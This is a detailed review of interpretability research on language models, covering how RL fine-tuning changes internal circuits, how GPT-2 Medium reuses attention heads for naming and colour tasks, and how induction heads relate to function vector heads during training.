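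Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, measured how strong connections are instead of which ones belong to a circuit. They used problems that models solved both before and after RL. RL on answers the model generated during training generally strengthened the connections and spread activity across more of them. Direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, had no consistent effect of this kind. The changes under RL could reflect stronger versions of old mechanisms, but the measure doesn't show what any connection does. The models had already gone through supervised fine-tuning before RL, so the study can't show what came from pretraining.

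### Patterns that last for several sentences

Reasoning takes many sentences, and fine-tuning might change the order of a model's steps more than the steps themselves. Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, studied this in three models distilled from R1 and in QwQ-32B. They recorded one activation at the end of each sentence and compressed it into a shorter list of numbers, z. They then assumed that the model is always in one of a few hidden states and that each state has its own rule for the next sentence:

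zₜ₊₁ = Aₛ zₜ + bₛ + noise

Here s is the current state, and Aₛ and bₛ are the numbers that define its rule. A separate table gives the probability of moving from each state to every other. The fitted states partly match recognisable stages of reasoning, such as checking a result or stating the final answer.

In all four pairs, the reasoning model moved between states less randomly than the base model. The states did not always last longer, despite the paper's title. The probability of staying in the same state rose from 0.70 to 0.82 in the Llama pair but fell from 0.78 to 0.77 in one of the Qwen pairs.

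Harrasse and colleagues also fitted the rules to one model and used them to predict the other. Predictions became 17% worse when they applied the reasoning model's rules to the base model, and 25% worse the other way round. They interpret this as a sign that fine-tuning reorganised a structure the base model already had. However, each model wrote its own text, so part of the drop may come from differences in the text. Having both models read the same text, as Ward and colleagues did, would remove those differences.

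In one experiment, they nudged the base model's activations every 20 tokens towards the state that the reasoning model would probably enter next. They used only problems that the base model had failed eight times in a row. With this steering, the base model solved 22% to 60% of the problems within eight attempts, depending on the model and the test.

The steering result needs a control, because the unsteered model scores zero only because the problems were chosen from those it had failed eight times. If the base model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 66% chance (0.95⁸) of failing eight times in a row, and then a 34% chance of succeeding at least once in the next eight attempts without steering. Eight new unsteered attempts at each problem would show how much of the improvement came from steering.

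With steering, Llama-3.1-8B solved 46% of the selected school word problems. This is the base model for which Venhoff and colleagues' hybrid recovered nothing. If the result still held with this control, it would suggest that their vectors had missed abilities the base model had.

### Whether RL lets a model solve new problems

The same disagreement has a version that doesn't involve looking inside the model. If RL only teaches a model to use what it has, then the base model should be able to solve the same problems given enough attempts. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If n recorded attempts at a problem include c correct ones, the estimate for that problem is

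pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With 2 correct answers in 16 attempts, pass@1 is 12.5% and pass@4 is 45%.

In 2025, Yue and colleagues found that RL-trained models outperform their base models when given few attempts at each problem, but that the base models catch up when both are given many. They argued that RL makes a model more reliable without widening the range of problems it can solve. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) contrasts this view with *ProRL* (2025), which argues that longer RL training lets a model solve some problems that its base model fails even after extensive sampling.

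Later results give some support to Yue and colleagues, at least for short training runs and easy problems. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* examined 29 school word problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved after RL but got wrong before RL when it always chose the most likely token. With random sampling, the base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment similar to the hybrid model on harder problems, using tokens instead of vectors. RL had raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They let the base model write the answers but substituted the RL model's token wherever the two models' first choices differed. Replacing about 4% of tokens this way raised accuracy to 18.4%, recovering about 90% of the gain from RL.

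Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the RL model usually does, raised its accuracy to 13.2%, a surprisingly large effect for one word. Fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait" did not reproduce the rest of the gain, which therefore seems to depend on the RL model's particular choices. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* similarly traced most of the gap between a small base model and a stronger reasoning model to about 8% of words, mainly in early planning.

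But the answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so 4% is about 250 tokens from the RL model per answer. Any of these could name a method or correct a number, which gives the base model much more information than a choice among a dozen vectors. The experiment shows that the base model can follow through on the RL model's decisions, but not that it already had what it needed to make them.

With 256 attempts per problem, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the RL model. The base model, which varies its approach more, generated most of the combination's text, so the result fits the view that RL makes a model more reliable but somewhat less varied.

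At high values of k, a model can get credit for lucky answers. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and only the final answer counts. A program that guessed at random would get the right answer at least once in 256 attempts on about 23% of problems. A language model's guesses are not random, but some of the base model's rare successes could come from faulty reasoning.

Pass@k also can't show whether RL built a new mechanism. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It completes all ten about once in 1,000 attempts, so 256 attempts would probably all fail. If RL raises the success rate to 90% per step, the model solves the problem in about 35% of attempts. The problem looks newly solvable, but RL has only strengthened steps the model could already do. Conversely, RL might build a new, direct method for a problem that the base model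 occasionally solves by trial and error. To distinguish these cases, researchers would have to compare the internal mechanisms behind the base model's rare correct solutions with those behind the RL model's.

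## One set of attention heads, two language tasks

The studies discussed so far compare a model before and after further training. A single model can also reuse the same attention heads for two tasks. The best-known example is in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023), which found that GPT-2 Medium, an old language model with 384 attention heads, uses mostly the same heads to name an indirect object and to name the colour of an object.

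The study was a response to a common criticism of circuit research, which is that if a model handles every task with a different circuit, working out one circuit explains very little about the rest of the model.

### The two tasks

Chhabra and colleagues used the first task in their corruption experiments. A typical prompt describes Matthew and Robert having fun at school and ends with "Robert gave a ring to". The right answer is "Matthew", and GPT-2 Medium always gave it a higher score than "Robert".

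In the colour task, the prompt lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and includes a question about the colour of one of them. A solved example comes first, to show that the answer should be a colour. The model always answered with one of the three listed colours, but its answer was correct only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

Both tasks involve choosing among words that appeared earlier. Merullo and colleagues picked the colour task because they had already noticed this resemblance, so their result doesn't estimate how much two arbitrary tasks would share.

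### The two circuits

Merullo and colleagues found both circuits with path patching, as Prakash and colleagues did for entity tracking.

In the indirect-object task, duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that "Robert" has appeared before. Three inhibition heads use this signal to steer the mover heads away from Robert. The mover heads attend to Matthew instead and copy his name into the output. A negative mover head also attends to the second "Robert" and lowers that name's score. This head was the most important single head for the model's preference. In GPT-2 small, by contrast, the negative movers lower the correct name's score.

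In the colour task, mostly the same heads detect that the "pencil" in the question has appeared before. Three content-gatherer heads carry this information to the end of the prompt, where it directs the mover heads to "blue". When the researchers stopped the content gatherers from reading the question, accuracy fell to 35%, close to chance. Doing the same to three random heads from the same layers left accuracy at 49.9%.

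| Step | Indirect object | Colour | Heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a repeated word | "Robert" | "pencil" | mostly the same |
| Direct the mover heads | inhibition heads steer them away from "Robert" | content gatherers steer them towards "blue" | different |
| Copy the answer | "Matthew" | "blue" | mostly the same |
| Lower a wrong answer | negative mover lowers "Robert" | little effect | indirect object only |

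Repetition therefore signals a name to avoid in one task and an object that leads to the answer in the other.

### Counting the shared heads

The researchers kept the top 2% of heads at each step of path patching. The two circuits together contained 32 heads, of which 25 (78%) belonged to both. The three inhibition heads and the negative mover appeared only in the indirect-object circuit, and the three content gatherers only in the colour circuit. Two random sets of the same sizes, 29 and 28 heads, would share about two.

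Merullo and colleagues caution that researchers have no settled way to measure overlap because they have no settled rule for which heads belong to a circuit. The paper uses 2% because it was the lowest threshold that captured the heads identified in both tasks. The overlap count also ignores how much each head contributes. For example, one mover head is the most important for colours, while another matters much more for names.

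For contrast, they examined the circuit that completes a sentence about a war starting in 1732 with a later year. It relies mostly on MLP layers. Only three of its 18 components (17%) also belonged to the indirect-object circuit, and four (22%) to the colour circuit. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the 78%, which is a share of two circuits' combined components. Calculated the same way, they would be roughly 7% and 10%.

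A circuit for naming capital cities shared four of its 16 components with each of the language circuits, and all four were mover heads, so high overlap is not inevitable. But both comparison tasks depend heavily on MLP layers, which the original 78% figure excludes. A fairer comparison would use an unrelated task that depends on attention heads to the same extent.

The overlap was smaller in larger models. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the strongest direct effect on each task, and found five in common in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Yet at least five of GPT-2 XL's ten indirect-object heads behaved the same way on the colour task, four as movers and one as a negative mover. They weren't among the ten strongest heads on that task, so counting shared top heads can miss an operation that both tasks use.

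### Repairing the colour circuit

The inhibition heads are active in the colour task, but replacing their output made the model slightly better. They spread their attention over all three colours and the answer to the solved example. The negative mover attends mostly to the first token of the prompt and has little effect.

Merullo and colleagues predicted that these heads would help if they attended to the wrong colours. They forced all four heads to divide their attention equally between the two wrong answers, which are black and yellow in the pencil example. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. On 1,000 prompts, the intervention corrected 441 of the 504 mistakes and introduced no new ones. Accuracy was 81.5% when they changed only the inhibition heads and 78.1% when they changed only the negative mover.

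This is better evidence than overlap because it tests a prediction about what the heads do. If the inhibition heads work as they do with names, the mover heads should attend less to the wrong colours. Their attention to those colours fell by 8.7% on average, and their direct contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. The heads that gained most were generally those that had already mattered most. So the connection between the inhibition heads and the mover heads works for colours as well as names.

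The rise in accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers had to know the answer to choose which colours to suppress. The negative mover lowers the score of whatever it attends to, so pointing it at the wrong colours comes close to giving the model the answer. The inhibition heads are a better test because they act mainly through the mover heads. A useful control would be to force other heads in the same layers to attend to the wrong colours.

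GPT-2 Medium does not normally use its inhibition heads to choose colours; the experimenters made it do so. Merullo and colleagues suspect that the signal about which object matters arrives too late for these heads to use, since the main content gatherers are in layers 11 and 12 and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13.

Studies of GPT-2 small help explain why an inhibition signal could work for different kinds of words. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which first described the indirect-object circuit, found that the signal from the duplicate-token and induction heads mostly conveys the repeated name's position. Patching in a signal from a sentence that repeated a different name in the same position had almost no effect.

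In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) later isolated part of an inhibition head's output. By scaling a single direction up or down, they could make a mover head avoid either the first name or the second. Interventions based on this mechanism also improved recall of items from a list, often by more than 20%. This is good evidence that the operation does not depend on the particular words.

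### Three explanations for overlap

The model may perform the same operation in both tasks, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. Or the shared components may do something that nearly every task needs, such as keeping track of word order. The overlap could also be an artefact of comparing large components. An MLP layer contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can use entirely different neurons and still appear to share the layer.

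Li and Subramani argue that studies of circuit reuse, including the one on GPT-2 Medium, have not ruled out the second explanation. They tested five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, naming the indirect object, a multiple-choice question about colours, and an easy and a hard set of science questions.

For each of 1,000 examples per task, they kept the top 10% of attention heads and MLP layers. A task's circuit consisted of the components that appeared in at least half of its examples. They then disabled each circuit in turn and measured a "specificity gap":

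gap = accuracy lost by disabling the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost by disabling another task's circuit

If disabling the addition circuit lowered the addition score by 60 points, and disabling the other circuits lowered it by 59 on average, the gap would be 1 point. The actual gap averaged 0.7 points for circuits found with EAP-IG and 5.4 for those found with relevance patching. The circuits therefore gave very little information about what distinguished one task from another.

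With EAP-IG, the average overlap between the circuits for two tasks was 0.56, measured the same way as the 78% figure. At that overlap, two circuits of 50 components each would share about 36. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, so changing the search method changed the circuit more than changing the task did.

MLP layers account for much of this overlap. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six EAP-IG circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP layers. In the Gemma models, the circuits consisted almost entirely of MLP layers, and the circuits for Boolean logic and indirect objects were sometimes identical.

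Merullo and colleagues counted only attention heads in their two main circuits, so shared MLP layers can't explain the 78% overlap. But shared heads can be generic too. One of the three heads in Llama's common set attends mostly to the start of the text. Another directs 34% of its attention to the digits in addition problems and 47% to the names in indirect-object sentences. If that head copies whatever is relevant, it performs an operation that many tasks need, and the first two explanations differ only in degree.

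A first test is to compare the shared heads with random ones. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) selected eight heads in Pythia-410M using artificial prompts made of repeated symbols. Disabling these heads reduced accuracy by 8.2 percentage points on a task of identifying which of two claims had more supporting reports. Disabling random sets with the same number of heads in each layer reduced it by only 0.8 points.

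But disabling generic heads would also do more damage than disabling random ones, so the comparison needs unrelated tasks too. Researchers could disable the 25 shared heads in GPT-2 Medium and test the model on grammar and general knowledge. If performance fell as much on these tests as on naming people and colours, most of the overlap would be generic.

### Smaller components and connections

When Li and Subramani built circuits from individual MLP neurons, the specificity gap rose to 29.4 points with EAP-IG and 26.8 with relevance patching. This suggests that large components do hide differences between tasks. But the selected neurons varied greatly between examples. With EAP-IG, the task's circuit typically covered only 3.9% of the neurons selected for a single example, compared with 88.6% for heads and MLP layers. For the indirect-object task, however, disabling the neuron circuit had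 no effect on accuracy.

Circuits made of edges can also distinguish tasks that use the same components. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) compared ten tasks in five models. They tested whether one task's edges were enough to perform another by replacing the activity on all other edges with activity from altered prompts.

The circuits for calculating 2 * 1 + 3 were similar whether the expression appeared in numerals or words. But writing the same expression out in words, without calculating it, used a rather different circuit. The arithmetic circuits did poorly on the grammar tasks, as did the grammar circuits on arithmetic. These results differ from Li and Subramani's, although both studies used EAP-IG. The difference may come from using edges, or from testing whether a circuit is sufficient for a task instead of whether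 the task needs it.

Some pairs of circuits shared few edges but still supported each other's tasks. Kisako and colleagues suggest that a few shared edges may account for much of this effect. Low overlap therefore doesn't prove that two mechanisms are independent.

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, studied tasks whose relationships they knew in advance. They trained a small transformer, with about 58 million parameters, to perform ten operations on strings of symbols, then identified the circuit of neurons that mattered for each operation. Most pairs of circuits overlapped by 0.20 to 0.30, but the overlaps were 0.36 to 0.42 for three operations that rearrange a string: reversing it, swapping its ends and moving its first symbol to the end.

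Even so, these three circuits were mostly poor at each other's tasks. The best result came from the swapping circuit, which reversed strings with 27% accuracy, while the reversing circuit swapped ends with only 1% accuracy. The circuit for writing a string twice was 90% accurate at copying it once, although its overlap with the copying circuit was only 0.27. Overlap between two circuits is evidently a poor guide to whether one can perform the other's task.

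Mondorf and colleagues also combined the circuit for writing a string twice with the one for reversing it. Neither circuit alone could repeat just the last symbol, but the combined circuit did so correctly 78% of the time. The researchers suggest this shows some modularity. However, the combined circuit contains about 28% of the network's activations, nearly twice as many as the circuit for repeating the last symbol, and may include much of that circuit. Adding random neurons to one of the original circuits would show how much of the gain came from size alone.

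### Whether overlap predicts performance

If two tasks share an operation, using the shared components should help the model get the answer right. De Varda, Pandey and colleagues tested this in 13 models in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026). They found the top 1% of MLP neurons for addition and subtraction, first for problems written in numerals and then for problems written in words. The models' median accuracy with numerals was 87.4%.

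| Problems in words | Median accuracy | Average overlap with numerals | Correlation between overlap and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

Models with more overlap were generally more accurate, although the overlap was never large. There were only 13 models, and this pattern could partly reflect differences in their general ability. The results within each model are more convincing. In 12 of the 13, the neurons for numerals contributed more to the English problems that the model solved than to those it got wrong. The model almost always failed when these neurons contributed little, though it could still make mistakes when they contributed a lot.

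That pattern fits a shared operation better than generic machinery, because we would expect generic machinery to be active whether or not the answer was right. But as de Varda and colleagues acknowledge, shared neurons don't show what the model computes with them. How evenly a model spread its probability over possible answers predicted its accuracy at least as well.

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) also reports a small core of neurons that is used for arithmetic in symbols, code and word problems. The overlap between these forms was highest for this core and fell when the researchers added lower-ranked neurons. They argue that the overlap would have risen if it came from a large pool of generic neurons. A small core could still be generic, so the same neurons need to be tested on tasks without arithmetic.

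### Two abilities from one training run

Even if GPT-2 Medium performs the same operation on names and colours, this doesn't show that the operation developed for one task and was later reused for the other. The model acquired both abilities in a single pretraining run, on text that contained names and colours throughout. As with the head that served both stories and contracts, either use may have come first, or the mover heads may have served both from the beginning.

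Checkpoints saved during training could help. OpenAI released only the finished version of GPT-2, but checkpoints are available for other models. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) followed the indirect-object task through the training of three Pythia models with 160 million to 1 billion parameters. Early in training, the models chose the wrong name more often than the right one. At step 2,000 of 143,000, the smallest model chose correctly between the two names only 32% of the time, even though its general predictions kept improving. The same thing happened in nine other training runs that varied the random seed, data order or starting weights.

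At that stage, some heads were already copying the repeated name. When the researchers changed what these heads read at the name's first appearance, their output changed to match the new name. In the smallest model, the head that would later suppress the repeated name gave less than 1% of its attention to the name's second appearance. Putting the suppressing head's final weights into the early model produced 35% to 68% of the improvement seen by the end of training, depending on the model. Copying therefore came first, and the later development of suppression explains a good part of the recovery.

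A similar study could track how heads copy names and colours during training. If some heads copied names by step 5,000 but had no effect on colours until step 20,000, when heads in earlier layers began directing them to colours, that would be good evidence of recruitment. If the heads copied names and colours equally well from the start, they probably learned a general operation.

OLMo-2-1B may offer a natural version of this test. Li and Subramani found that its indirect-object circuit already mattered after 9 billion tokens of training. The model's accuracy on the multiple-choice colour questions stayed near chance through about 4 trillion tokens, then rose from 38% to 98% in the final stage, which used a different mixture of data. Researchers could identify the indirect-object heads just before that stage, then test whether disabling them after it ruins the model's answers to the colour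 questions.

Checkpoints can show which use came first, but not whether the later one depended on it. Name copying might come first because names are more common in the training text. To test for dependence, researchers could train small models from the same starting weights on text with different amounts of name copying. If a model trained on text with little name copying learned the colour task just as quickly, and with similar heads, name copying was not necessary for learning that task. If it learned more slowly, researchers would still need to disable the name-copying heads in the faster model while it learned the colour task, because the extra name-copying text could have helped in some other way.

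## Induction heads that turn into function vector heads

Checkpoints saved during training can show whether a head changed roles and which of two abilities came first. In the Pythia models, many of the heads that help a finished model pick up a task from examples had earlier copied repeated text. Researchers have also changed the training to see whether these task heads still form when the model gains little from copying.

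Both kinds of head contribute to in-context learning, which is a model's ability to use information in its prompt without a change to its weights. The term covers several abilities, and researchers disagreed about these heads partly because they had measured different abilities.

### How an induction head works

Suppose a text reads "Nadia Okafor sang and then Nadia", and each word is one token. A model with an induction head is likely to predict "Okafor", even if the name never appeared in its training data. This takes three steps:

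1. In an early layer, a previous-token head at "Okafor" attends one position back and adds to the residual stream the information that the preceding token was "Nadia".
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Nadia" has a query that matches positions preceded by "Nadia". It therefore attends to "Okafor".
3. The induction head copies the token it attends to, which raises the score of "Okafor".

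An induction head does not use the meaning of the words, so it completes A B C A with B even when the letters stand for random tokens.

The two heads have to be in different layers because "Okafor" and the second "Nadia" have nothing in common until the previous-token head links them. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, studied how this arrangement forms in a simplified two-layer transformer. They proved that, if all the weights start at zero, training can change them in only 19 independent ways, however large the network is. In experiments, three of the 19 were enough for an induction head, one for each step above. When training could adjust only those three, the head formed slightly sooner than usual. In this simple setting, an induction head can form without any other mechanism developing first.

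### How a function vector head works

The prompt "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" should be completed with "Cairo", which an induction head can't copy because it isn't in the prompt. At the last colon, an induction head would match the earlier colons and attend to the words after them, so it would favour "Athens" and "Beijing". A function vector head also attends mostly to the example answers, but it writes something closer to "give the capital" into the residual stream. Later layers then apply this to Egypt.

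Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found these heads by patching. They first averaged a head's output over many correct prompts for a task. Then they shuffled the answers in a prompt, so that Greece might go with Lima and China with Athens, and the examples no longer showed what the task was. Finally, they replaced the head's output on the shuffled prompt with the saved average and measured

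effect of the head = P(Cairo, with the replacement) − P(Cairo, without it)

If the replacement raised the probability of "Cairo" from 2% to 10%, the effect would be 0.08.

Todd and colleagues selected the ten attention heads, out of 448, with the largest average effect across tasks in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They summed these heads' average outputs for each task to get that task's function vector. When the prompt contained no examples, adding each task's vector to the model's activations raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. Given "When I think of the word [word], it usually means", the model produced the antonym 68% of the time with the vector and 0.3% without it.

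Todd and colleagues noticed that function vector heads attended to the prompt much as induction heads do, but some of them did not show the induction pattern on other text with repeated tokens.

### The 2022 hypothesis

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic had earlier proposed, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models. They based this on how suddenly the heads form, which in the models they studied happened between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. In the same window, the training loss showed a small bump and the models became much better at using earlier text. According to *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), Olsson and colleagues showed that induction heads form early in training in models of every size that have at least two layers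 and several attention heads.

To measure in-context learning, Olsson and colleagues compared how well a model predicts tokens early and late in a text. Later researchers call this the token-loss difference:

token-loss difference = loss on the 50th token − loss on the 500th token

If the loss averages 3.0 on the 50th token and 2.6 on the 500th, the extra 450 tokens of context lowered the loss by 0.4.

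Olsson and colleagues considered their evidence strong for small models made only of attention layers, where they could ablate the heads. For larger models, the evidence was mostly a correlation in time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, points out that even ablation shows only what a finished model depends on, not why the ability developed.

In one experiment that did address development, they altered the architecture so that a single layer could form an induction head. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning that they otherwise never develop, and in deeper models the sudden improvement came earlier. This is good evidence that induction heads cause the improvement in token-loss difference, but it doesn't show whether learning a task from examples also depends on them.

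### Which heads matter for learning from examples

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Seven were Pythia models, four were GPT-2 models, and one was Llama 2 7B.

They gave every head two scores. For the induction score, they showed the model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again:

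induction score = average attention from the second copy of token i to the first copy of token i + 1

A perfect induction head would have an induction score of 1. The function vector score is the effect Todd and colleagues measured, averaged over many tasks. Yin and Steinhardt treated the top 2% of heads on each score as the model's induction heads and function vector heads.

In seven of the 12 models, no head was both an induction head and a function vector head, and in the other five the overlap was 5% to 15%. Still, in most models, a typical function vector head had a higher induction score than 90% to 95% of all heads, and a typical induction head ranked about as high on the function vector score.

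This makes a simple ablation misleading. Ablating the top induction heads also removes any that score high as function vector heads, so a drop in accuracy could come from losing their function vector role. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated each ablation while leaving intact the top 2% of heads of the other kind. They tested the models on 19 tasks not used to calculate the scores, with ten examples in each prompt.

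In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads in this way reduced accuracy about as much as ablating random heads, but ablating function vector heads still reduced it substantially. The difference between the two effects grew with model size. In the smallest model, ablating either kind of head had about the same effect.

The token-loss difference showed the opposite pattern. In most of the larger models, it fell more when the researchers ablated induction heads than when they ablated function vector heads, although the contrast shrank with model size. Olsson and colleagues were therefore right about the quantity they measured, but that quantity is a poor guide to how well a model learns a task from examples. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) found both contrasts again in three models built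 to a 3-billion-parameter design.

### From one role to the other

Yin and Steinhardt also tracked the heads of all seven Pythia models across eight checkpoints. Induction heads appeared near step 1,000 of 143,000, after about 2 billion tokens. Their scores rose sharply, then levelled off or fell slightly. Function vector heads appeared near step 16,000, after about 34 billion tokens, and their scores kept rising until the end of training. These timings are approximate because there were so few checkpoints.

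Many heads that ended up with high function vector scores first had high induction scores, some as high as those of the heads that remained induction heads. Their induction scores then fell as their function vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that ended up as an induction head after being a function vector head.

This one-way pattern is weaker evidence than it seems. Most induction heads form early, when hardly any head has a high function vector score, so few heads could have changed from function vector heads to induction heads. To show that induction heads are especially likely to become function vector heads, researchers would need to compare them with other heads in the same layers.

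Induction heads can also turn into other kinds of heads. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) examined three models with about a billion active parameters at ten checkpoints each. The induction heads present when the ability first appeared made up only part of the final set. Of all the heads in either set, about a third were in both.

In Pythia 1B, three early induction heads became attention sinks, which attend mostly to the first token regardless of the text. Ablating them soon after they formed reduced accuracy on repeated random sequences by 10 percentage points, but ablating them at the end of training had no real effect. In OLMoE, the two strongest early induction heads became duplicate-token heads, which attend to the previous occurrence of the current token. Ablating one of these alone still lowered accuracy by 3 points, so it still contributed to induction.

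A falling induction score is therefore not enough to show that a head has become a function vector head. Xu did not measure function vector scores, so the two findings may overlap. A function vector head is of little use on a string of random tokens and might attend to the first token, so some of the heads that Xu classes as sinks could be useful on prompts with examples. Xu also found a few heads that became strong induction heads late in training. Measuring their earlier function vector scores would better test whether function vector heads ever turn into induction heads.

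The function vector score averages over tasks, so it can also hide differences in a head's effect between them. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, selected heads in three Pythia models by how strongly their effect on the answer depended on the examples. Some supported the right answer and others suppressed it. Ablating the suppressing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and task. One group of heads suppressed the right answer when the model had to infer a number rule but supported it when the model had to give antonyms. A head with strong but opposite effects on different tasks could have an average score near zero, so some of the lasting induction heads may do more with examples than their scores indicate.

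### Stepping stone or two jobs at once

One of Yin and Steinhardt's two conjectures is that induction heads are an early version of function vector heads. On this view, copying is simple to learn and gives the model some ability to use its context, and training then replaces it in some heads with a mechanism that works better.

The order of events and the fall in induction scores both fit this account. Function vector heads also tend to be in slightly deeper layers, which would make sense if their computation is more complex. The remaining induction heads contribute little to learning from examples, as we would expect if a better mechanism had taken over. The main difficulty is that some function vector heads had low induction scores throughout training, so they can't all have started as induction heads.

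The other conjecture is that these heads combine induction with another mechanism. On this account, the heads never stop doing induction, but their induction scores fall because they divide their attention between two or more mechanisms. This would explain why the scores are correlated in fully trained models.

Yin and Steinhardt think their ablations count against the view that combining induction with the function vector role is essential, because function vector heads outside the top 2% for induction still matter a great deal. But those heads may still do some induction. A head with a higher induction score than 93% of the others falls outside the top 2%, yet it could hardly count as a pure function vector head. A stricter test would ablate only function vector heads whose induction scores are below the model's median.

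In the country prompt, an induction head at the last colon already attends to "Athens" and "Beijing", which is where a function vector head gets its information. To turn one into the other, training might therefore only need to change what the head writes after reading those words, which would be repurposing. If the head kept nothing, the function vector head would be a new construction that happened to occur in a former induction head.

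Researchers could test this on a checkpoint from before the change by giving the early head its final output weights while keeping its original attention pattern. If the head's output then helped the finished model recognise the task, the original attention pattern would already have been good enough.

The models that Kapl and colleagues trained offer another way to study the change. One started with four layers, and the researchers repeatedly copied blocks of layers until it had 36. Its twelve strongest induction heads at the end descended from four heads in the original network. Ten of the twelve came from two heads that were already strong before the first copying. Six of the twelve strongest function vector heads descended from two ancestors.

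This resembles the spare gene Gould and Vrba described, since one copy of a head can change while another keeps doing the original job. If the function vector heads were good at induction earlier in training, the model would contain both the old mechanism and modified versions of it. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) reports that induction circuits can also carry over from one stage of training to the next.

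### Training with less reward for copying

Checkpoints can't show whether function vector heads would have formed without induction heads. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested this in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* by changing what the model learns from. Their method, HAPAX, is named after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text.

HAPAX ignores the model's loss on any token that an induction head could have predicted. In "Nadia Okafor sang and then Nadia Okafor", the loss on the second "Okafor" is ignored because the pair "Nadia Okafor" has already occurred, but the loss on the second "Nadia" counts because the pair "then Nadia" is new. The model still receives every token as input, but training doesn't reward it for predicting tokens that copying would get right.

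The researchers trained two models with a billion parameters each from the same starting weights, one normally and one with HAPAX. Both runs used the same settings and text collection as the Pythia models. Each model processed 41.7 billion tokens, and HAPAX left out the loss on 31.7% of them.

They had first tried to suppress induction heads directly, but models kept learning to copy as long as copying helped them predict the text. When they penalised the attention pattern, the model learned to read the same information from a neighbouring position and went on copying. When they reset every head whose induction score exceeded 0.3, a smaller model ended up with three times as many induction heads as usual.

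HAPAX worked much better. By the end of training, accuracy on repeated random sequences was 66% lower than in the ordinary model. To check whether learning from fewer tokens explained the drop, the researchers trained a third model that ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, this third model completed 93.5% of the sequences correctly, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the HAPAX model.

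They then tested the models on 34 tasks, such as naming capitals and forming plurals, where the model has to produce an answer instead of finding it in the question. Each prompt contained five examples. In tasks with few possible answers, the right one often appears among the examples by chance, so a model can do well by copying. They therefore also ran a version that kept the right answer out of the examples. The table shows the overall accuracy and four of the tasks.

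| Task | Ordinary model | HAPAX | Ordinary model, answer kept out | HAPAX, answer kept out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 34 tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |
| Country to capital | 29.6% | 42.3% | 30.7% | 42.3% |
| Singular to plural | 63.9% | 76.6% | 63.9% | 76.6% |
| Capitalise a whole word | 78.2% | 59.0% | 78.2% | 59.0% |
| Sentiment of a text | 64.6% | 17.4% | 2.7% | 36.8% |

The sentiment task shows why the averages can mislead. Its answer is either positive or negative, so when the correct answer is kept out of the examples, all five have the other answer. A model that copies will then almost always fail, even if it understands the task. This exaggerates HAPAX's advantage in the second version, just as copying inflates the ordinary model's score in the first.

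Capitals and plurals are a fairer test because each question has its own answer, and keeping that answer out of the examples makes little difference. The HAPAX model was clearly better at both. It was worse at capitalising whole words, perhaps because that task is close to copying.

When the answer was kept out of the examples, both models also learned to do these tasks at about the same time. The ordinary model's token-loss difference improved suddenly during training, while HAPAX's got worse. But when the researchers measured it only at positions where copying could not give the right token, they found no significant difference between the two models. The sudden improvement in the ordinary model therefore mostly reflects copying.

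Function vector heads still formed in the HAPAX model, and ablating them hurt its performance on these tasks more than ablating the heads with the highest induction scores did. The two models may work somewhat differently. Ablating just two previous-token heads reduced the ordinary model's accuracy almost to zero but harmed the HAPAX model less, which seems to distribute the computation over more components.

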